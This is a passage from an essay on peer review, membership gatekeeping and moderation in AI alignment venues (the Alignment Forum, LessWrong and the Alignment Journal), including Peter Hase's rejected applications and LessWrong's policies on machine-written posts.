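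One of the reviewers, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, wrote a public summary, which *An Alignment Journal* reproduces. He thought the paper's more significant contribution was probably its definition of a "fair" decision problem, roughly one that penalises a method only for the decisions it makes. But he warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed by the proofs. The paper also assumed that copies of an agent could recognise one another and coordinate. It treated two copies that see different colours as equivalent to a single agent that might see either colour. This equivalence is incompatible with some theories of decision-making, so the framework was less useful for comparing Demski's preferred theory with its rivals.

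Herrmann's review added a short, signed account of these limits that a non-specialist could find. He found no false theorem, and Demski had openly acknowledged some of the limits, but a funder who read the review would know what Demski had proved, what he had assumed, and which parts an expert considered important.

Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast published online in 2025. A critic later wrote a long analysis of errors in its modelling. The economist Tyler Cowen called the critique excellent and took it as a reason the authors should have submitted their work to a journal. One writer on LessWrong found this baffling. A reader explained that journal reviewers could have made such careful criticisms before the forecast reached its audience.

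Journal reviewers could have examined the model too, although an unpaid reviewer with many other papers to read might not have done it so thoroughly. Publishing the forecast online attracted someone who badly wanted to examine it, but the forecast was famous. According to *An Alignment Journal*, online feedback is very uneven, and all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. An unknown author is therefore more likely to need a journal editor, who has to find a reviewer even for a paper that nobody is talking about.

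### Paying for better reviews

Commenters on Habryka's proposal also suggested several designs for a replacement. One favoured a scheme by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which people would subscribe to papers approved by reviewers or groups they trusted. Votes from people who hadn't read the work would not count. Another had helped try to adapt OpenReview, a website that many conferences use, along these lines. The attempt failed because the design grew complicated faster than anyone could build it.

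The same commenter was considering a journal that would pay for high-effort reviews. It would turn down unsuitable papers within about a week and return the first reviews in two weeks. In the most ambitious version, people would bet on each paper's eventual impact, and reviews by those who made money on their bets would carry more weight. Another participant said that several people had suggested journals or conferences before, but they were busy with other things and didn't know how to do it well.

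The organisers of ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, with another $100 for the reviewer who wrote the public summary. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost about $850, including the summary. At that price, reviews of the 88 alignment posts in Habryka's list would have cost $74,800. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the summaries, though the organisers had worried that they would fight.

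The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the early speed came from the money and how much from the conference deadline. When they described the experiment, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of it.

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel used this experience to plan the Alignment Journal. They expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. Under one suggested schedule, a reviewer would earn a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work. They would also earn $100 for each week saved on a four-week deadline and $300 for the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished in two weeks, would therefore earn $1,000 for the review, $200 for speed and $300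 for the summary, or $1,500 in total.

Paying reviewers creates its own problems. Reviewers might suspect editors of paying more to friends or for favourable reports, and outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket donations. Many government employees and foreign students can't accept payment. The founders therefore called the scheme an experiment that they might change or drop.

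The journal's plan for the summaries may matter more for credentials. The journal will normally publish reviewers' names when it accepts a paper, and reviewers can choose to sign the summary. Someone who signs several good summaries will have a public record of judging other people's work, which neither Alignment Forum membership nor high karma provided. Any researcher can volunteer to review a particular paper, so a newcomer could build such a record without an invitation, provided the editors accept their expertise.

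The founders also plan to let authors and reviewers use AI tools freely. They may buy a specialised AI report on each paper, at $30 to $50, but would probably hold it back until the human reviewers had written theirs. In its survey of automated tools, the Alignment Journal also considers giving reviewers private AI feedback on their drafts, as the ICLR conference did in 2025. This could catch careless reviews cheaply, but it can't establish whether alignment researchers should care about the result.

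The Alignment Journal asks its reviewers to judge both correctness and value, which the forum tended to treat unequally. A paper's claims must be correct, and its caveats must have the prominence they deserve. The paper must also offer insight into intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The eight senior editors who oversee these decisions include Vanessa Kosoy, who regularly won the old AI Alignment Prize, and Paul Christiano, who funded most of that prize, is an adviser. But the editors also include Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor at Stanford, so a funder should learn something from acceptance that they would not learn from more praise by the forum's regulars.

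In the autumn of 2026 the journal was still accepting submissions only by invitation, and planned to open them to everyone in October. The editors intend to reject several kinds of writing without review, including surveys without deep synthesis and essays about research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They also normally require each submission to be on arXiv or a similar site first. An author with a good idea and a well-received forum post may therefore still have much work to do before anyone at the journal reads it.

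## How open was the system to newcomers and outsiders?

Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, and until 2023 anyone could publish an alignment post on LessWrong within minutes. Getting a membership decision from the forum's administrators was much harder. In the best-documented attempt, Peter Hase, a doctoral student researching interpretability at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, applied three times and received no answer.

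### Peter Hase's three applications

Hase began writing a survey of interpretability research in August 2020. Owen Shen, already a forum member, joined him, and they eventually summarised 70 papers. Hase applied for membership twice that year. In the second application, he explained that he did interpretability research and was partway through a doctorate.

Shen knew Ben Pace of the LessWrong team and wrote to him in December. Pace suggested that they publish the survey on LessWrong, after which the moderators could promote it. They declined because Shen could post it on the Alignment Forum himself. Hase then applied a third time and described the collaboration. A week before they published, Shen wrote to Pace again, and Hase learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. Hase estimates in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that this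 was about six months after his first application.

The survey appeared in April 2021 from Shen's account. The site listed Hase as a co-author, but he couldn't reply to comments or correct the text, so Shen did both. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the survey had changed anything. A moderator replied that they would not make Hase a member, then admitted that nobody was responsible for such decisions and that they were hesitant to decide alone. Soon afterwards the moderator said the team was too busy to look into it for a few weeks. Hase published his complaint about two weeks later.

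An administrator apologised and explained that some of the causes were mundane. A software bug stopped co-authors from answering comments on a post, though its main author could. Shen had twice contacted Pace on Facebook Messenger, but Pace was busy with other projects each time and treated the messages as a chat among friends. Messages sent through a chat button in the corner of the site usually reached an administrator within 24 hours, but Hase had never realised what the button was for, and Shen had turned it off years earlier and forgotten about it.

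Hase's friend on the inside, Shen, may have slowed him down, but Hase had turned to Shen only because the official form had produced nothing.

After the complaint, the team considered Hase's case and turned him down, although the administrator called his survey great and admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability. The refusal was consistent with the requirement of a long record of good work, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2018 admission of the Summer Fellows, who had met the right people at an event.

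### What his later career shows

Hase writes in *(Old) News* that he held a Google fellowship during his doctorate and started a residency at the AI company Anthropic in 2024 to work on safety with Sam Bowman. That August, Filan (2024) interviewed him about his research in episode 35 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, lists him as a senior science associate on its AI interpretability and trustworthy AI programmes. It also mentions several awards he received at major AI conferences.

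The administrators had compared a forum member to a conference reviewer or editor. Hase eventually gained that kind of authority in his own specialty through academia, agreeing in 2024 to serve as a senior area chair for ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

The administrators had to judge the record he had in 2021, and most of these achievements came later, so they don't prove that the refusal was a mistake. If the administrators turned down 20 promising doctoral students and 5 later became prominent, each of those 5 refusals would look like an error, even though the administrators might have had no way to pick those students out at the time. Nobody knows how many people they turned down or what happened to the others.

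His career is better evidence of the blind spot, because he succeeded in the area the administrator admitted to not following, through conferences that were already publishing such work.

It also suggests that the refusal did Hase fairly little harm, and he wrote at the time that it didn't trouble him much personally. He had a supervisor, a fellowship and papers that employers outside the forum could understand. A self-taught applicant who waited six months for an answer would have lost much more, and would have been less likely to write a public complaint that people took seriously.

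### What did "closed" mean?

Hase called the forum closed, and the discussion soon became partly an argument about what that word meant. He meant that a stranger had no working way to become a member, while the administrator meant that only good material appeared there, as in a selective journal.

Hase argued that academic discussion wasn't closed in his sense, because anyone can in theory submit a paper to a conference, attend if it gets in, and join the conversation. He thought it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his survey onto the forum. The administrator replied that this was the wrong comparison, because newcomers didn't need membership to be heard, and that writing a LessWrong post and perhaps messaging an administrator was far less trouble than submitting to a journal. Journals also don't usually let readers comment.

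Rohin Shah suggested that everyone stop saying "closed" and ask separately whether the forum was publicly readable, so that outsiders could follow the discussion, and whether it was publicly writable, so that they could contribute. He had always thought the forum made alignment discussion much more readable than academic discussion. Before Hase's complaint, he would have said that academia was more writable. After reading the discussion, he thought the forum was more writable, but he expected academics to keep thinking the opposite.

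Shah had already given two reasons why academia was less open than it looked. If the forum resembled researchers' conversations at conferences, it should be compared with those conversations, which are usually private. And although reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, authors still have to follow norms that only existing academics know, many of which have little to do with quality. He conceded that the comparison with private conversation didn't fit Hase's survey, which was close to a literature review that an academic venue could publish.

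A forum is open only to people who know how to post on it. Shah, one of the eight people who could promote LessWrong posts, had not thought of those posts as submissions, because nobody seemed to him to be deliberately choosing which ones to promote. The administrator received only one or two promotion requests a month and could easily have handled ten times as many. This suggests that few newcomers knew they could ask.

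The member who had helped design the system at first defended its membership standards as opaque "by necessity". After reading more of the discussion, they were fairly persuaded that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but did not know how to make it so without too much extra work.

Hase proposed a separate channel on the forum where members could read and promote new posters' work without it going through LessWrong. The administrator thought the forum might lose too many regular readers if it separated from LessWrong, and said the team was already swamped. The review queue that opened in August 2021 was a compromise, since outsiders' submissions still went through LessWrong.

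### Three people with the same idea

Shah's comparison with academia leaves out how much the system's openness depended on who was trying to contribute. It could differ for an unknown amateur, an academic who had never heard of LessWrong, and a friend of a forum member, even if all three had equally good ideas.

| | On the Alignment Forum | At a machine learning conference |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown amateur | Learn what LessWrong's readers expect, publish there, ask for a decision | Learn to write an academic paper, submit it, wait months |
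| Academic new to LessWrong | Find out how the two sites are connected, then write for unfamiliar readers | Submit a paper in the usual way |
| Friend of a member | Write with the member, or ask them for help | Submit like everyone else, with better advice |

The Alignment Forum is probably the best option for an amateur. In 2023 a LessWrong moderator advised newcomers to spend about 20 hours reading and thinking before they wrote about AI. If each post then takes 15 hours and the administrators accept one in ten, an amateur can expect to spend about 170 hours to get one accepted. If a conference paper takes 200 hours, each resubmission takes another 20, and the conference accepts one in four submissions, an amateur can expect to spend about 260 hours to get a paper accepted. At four months per attempt, that would take about 16 months.

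The result depends heavily on the forum's acceptance rate, which the administrators haven't published. If it were one in thirty, the amateur would need about 470 hours. But readers might comment on each attempt within a day, which few conferences can offer, so later posts would probably be better than the first.

Academics are in almost the opposite position, since they already know how to write conference papers and need them for their careers. In early 2021, if they followed a link to the forum and tried to comment, they saw a comment box and a submit button. When they pressed the button, the site asked them to log in, and if they weren't members, the box and their comment disappeared. The researcher Steven Byrnes had noticed the misleading box and was planning to add his email address or a LessWrong link to the end of some posts. The administrator promised to fix the bug.

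Even without the bug, few academics would have guessed that they should comment on a different website. One participant argued that people who ignored the FAQ pinned to the front page had only themselves to blame. A member who read many posts on the forum replied that they had never noticed the FAQ.

Many academics also had reasons to avoid LessWrong. Hase saw it as a site about rationality and didn't want his survey to appear only there, because he had a general academic audience on Twitter. He said people applying for professorships still kept quiet about long-term AI safety in their job talks because mentioning it would lose them an offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. The administrator accepted that the link to LessWrong carried some risk to the field's reputation but thought the link was worthwhile overall.

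Outsiders who were friends with a member had the easiest time on the forum. Hase's survey, for example, went up without any moderator's approval while his applications went unanswered, but Shen had to post it and handle every reply. A member could also promote a friend's comment with one click, and an administrator might later recognise the friend's name.

A friend helps less at a conference, where an experienced researcher can explain the unwritten norms and improve a draft but can't put the paper in the proceedings. So the forum may well have been easier to write for than a conference on average, as Shah concluded, while giving a bigger advantage to people with connections. Hase worried about this advantage when he warned the administrators against looking like an "old boys' club".

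### Were the other complaints justified?

In 2019 a non-member complained that the moderators seemed to choose arbitrarily which of his posts to promote. They had promoted his comparison of decision theories but not his post on deliberation or two questions he had asked, one of which Shah had answered. He thought all three were more relevant than the comparison. He couldn't tell whether every moderator had read and rejected them or nobody had looked.

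An administrator thought the second explanation more likely, so the complaint was justified. The user asked the moderators to remove all his work from the forum if they couldn't improve the selection, because visitors to his profile would get a misleading impression of his alignment research. A funder who read only that profile would have judged him on one post, without knowing that the selection was mostly accidental.

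Another author had a weaker complaint, that LessWrong's moderators refused to publish his proposal for aligning AI with the survival of life. By his account, they first told him the post was too simple, and after he added detail, they told him it was too complex, so he simplified it. A moderator then said they weren't reading it closely enough to judge it and didn't expect to approve any version as his first post. When he raised the matter in an open discussion thread, they banned him. He then posted on the EA Forum, accusing LessWrong of gatekeeping.

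A reader there found the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow. The author agreed that he could have ordered it better and cut some of it. He also thought the moderators had turned away diversity and that admins acted like dictators. But they had asked for something simpler on another topic, and he hadn't wanted to write that just to unlock his account.

Still, the author was right that nobody had assessed his idea. The moderators judged that it wasn't worth the time to understand, as Christiano had done more politely with Forrest Landry. This is usually sensible when an unknown person sends a confusing manuscript, but it means the rejection was evidence only about the writing. His other complaint, about contradictory feedback, is harder to judge from one side of the correspondence, though a clear refusal at the start would have saved him several drafts.

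Someone else who couldn't post on the Alignment Forum complained that decent AI posts on LessWrong often got lost in the noise, and listed several. Another reader called one of them bad because its author didn't seem to understand the basic arguments for AI risk. The person who had complained removed that post from the list but still thought another one deserved more attention. One reader's judgment of one post doesn't settle whether good work was being missed, but it shows that posts that get little attention aren't necessarily underrated.

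### What nobody counted

Complaints can show that a process failed, but telling whether it failed some groups more than others would require figures on who applied, who became a member and who had work promoted. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of members by country, gender or current employer. The best available description is still the founders' short list of members' main employers at launch.

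A researcher could probably work out many members' employers from the public member list, but would need figures for the whole field to compare them with. A membership in which 10 of 100 people lived outside North America and Europe would look fair if 10 per cent of alignment researchers lived there, but much less fair if 40 per cent did. Even a large gap wouldn't show whether the administrators had turned people down or those people had never heard of the forum.

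### Screening new users after 2023

Somebody without connections depended on LessWrong staying open. In April 2023 its moderators began to restrict it. Raemon (2023), in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, wrote that many new users were arriving to discuss AI and had little interest in the site's standards of argument. The team would hide new users' comments until a moderator approved them. Users would also need a little karma, probably 1 to 10 points, before they could vote.

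Raemon compared LessWrong to a university, which has room for students as well as professors but doesn't admit everyone, and described a first post as "something like an admissions-essay". Moderators were processing many posts a day and had little time for each, so he advised newcomers to explain their main point in about three sentences at the start. Long manifestos and fiction were more likely to be rejected.

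Posts about AI had to meet a higher standard because there were so many of them. Raemon recommended about 16 hours of background reading and 4 hours of serious thought about one unanswered question before writing. He was happy to filter out people who had confused ideas about AI and wouldn't do that much work. That doesn't seem excessive for anyone who hopes to do research. But in its draft explanation for rejected authors, the team put the site's core readings at over half a million words, which would take more than 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

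Raemon acknowledged that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that groupthink was an obvious hazard. One commenter wanted the moderators to make clear that newcomers could challenge the community's basic assumptions, as long as they didn't repeat objections that had already been answered many times. The team replied that this was why it had asked authors, in its draft, to acknowledge earlier discussion. The commenter answered that someone with a new and good argument shouldn't have to. The commenter had a point, since an outsider who has spotted a real mistake may not know the community's earlier discussions. But a moderator with a few minutes per post will find it much easier to notice that a post doesn't link to those discussions than to recognize that its argument is new.

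The Alignment Forum had a similar problem with shared background. A reader objected that nobody should need to read the Sequences to post about interpretability. The administrator who wished the field had another forum preferred interpretability work by people who had read them, because the work required a good understanding of probability, causality and the philosophy of science, though it didn't much matter where they had learned these subjects. That preference was reasonable for a reader, but many interpretability researchers had trained in machine learning departments and would have had to demonstrate this background in an unfamiliar style.

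The moderators tried to make the stricter screening accountable. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a team member reviewed every new user's first submission before it went live, and the site displayed rejected submissions publicly, usually with a reason. Common reasons included introductory AI content, muddled reasoning and failure to address earlier discussion. Authors could appeal by message, in an open thread or in their own post.

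One reader respected the moderators more after looking through the rejected posts. These included an article in Chinese, a video message to Eliezer Yudkowsky and an account of hearing voices at night. Many others were beginners' questions and mediocre stories about AI, which were probably harder to decide on.

The team thought newcomers should now be less afraid to post, because a moderator would judge their work privately instead of many strangers downvoting it. But rejected posts stayed visible, whereas an academic can often submit a bad first paper without the public seeing it. The screening also reversed part of the arrangement behind the 2021 queue, because first-time authors now had to satisfy a LessWrong moderator before other readers could help them.

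Academic sites later came under similar pressure. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers before peer review, turned away most new submissions about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, give them time to write a policy, and encourage authors to find other outlets. By then, an unknown author couldn't count on a preprint server as an open alternative to a forum.

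### Machine-written submissions

LessWrong adopted its first policy on text from large language models (LLMs) on 24 March 2025, according to Gwern's *LLM acceptable use policy*. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established users to write with AI assistance if they added significant value, vouched for everything and spent at least a minute checking and editing every 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. First-time writers could not use any AI-written text.

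In 2026 the team announced a new policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* and admitted that the old one had been unfair in practice. The old policy forbade the typical style of an AI assistant, which amounted to a ban, and moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones. Under the new rules, authors had to put text that an LLM had written or substantially edited in labelled blocks or a collapsible section. Software would reject any post that scored too high for unlabelled machine writing, whether its author was new or established. The team also lowered the score that triggered rejection.

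Established authors were still treated differently in one respect. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, said he often dictated a draft, had an LLM turn it into prose in his own style, and edited the result. He worried that he would have to label several of his popular posts as machine-written. The moderators looked at four and told him they were fine. One commenter elsewhere inferred that Nanda had a different rule, and thought this made sense given his record of good work.

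The site's detector gave all four posts a score of zero, and it would have given identical text by an unknown author the same score. Nanda's advantage was that he could ask in public and get a detailed answer. The team was willing to check other people's posts privately before publication, but a newcomer might not know this or might not dare to ask.

One moderator was willing to trust people with AI-assisted writing if they had written several posts with more than 100 karma, or obviously could. High karma would then have been a credential for using a tool that newcomers couldn't use. Another member of the team had found that high-karma users also misjudged whether they stood behind text an LLM had helped write, though less often than new users did.

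Critics worried about non-native English speakers, for whom an LLM is a good translator, and about detectors that mistake human writing for a machine's. The chance that a rejected post was written by a human depends partly on who is submitting. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 4 per cent of human ones. If new users submit 150 machine-written posts and 50 human ones, it rejects 135 machine-written posts and 2 human ones. If established users submit 10 machine-written posts and 190 human ones, it rejects 9 machine-written posts and about 8 human ones.

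Nearly half of the rejections of established users' posts would therefore be mistakes, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the rejections of newcomers' posts. But an honest newcomer has the same 4 per cent risk of being wrongly rejected as an honest established user, and a moderator who knows that rejections of newcomers are almost always right has less reason to take a newcomer's appeal seriously.

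*A letter to the Editor* is by a new member who read the moderators' comments on rejected posts to learn the rules, and was surprised by how many they had rejected as definitely or possibly machine-written. None of the policy announcements gives a total or a rejection rate. Since the rejected posts are public, somebody could count them and compare the number with new users' accepted posts. The count would miss people who read the requirements and decided not to submit.
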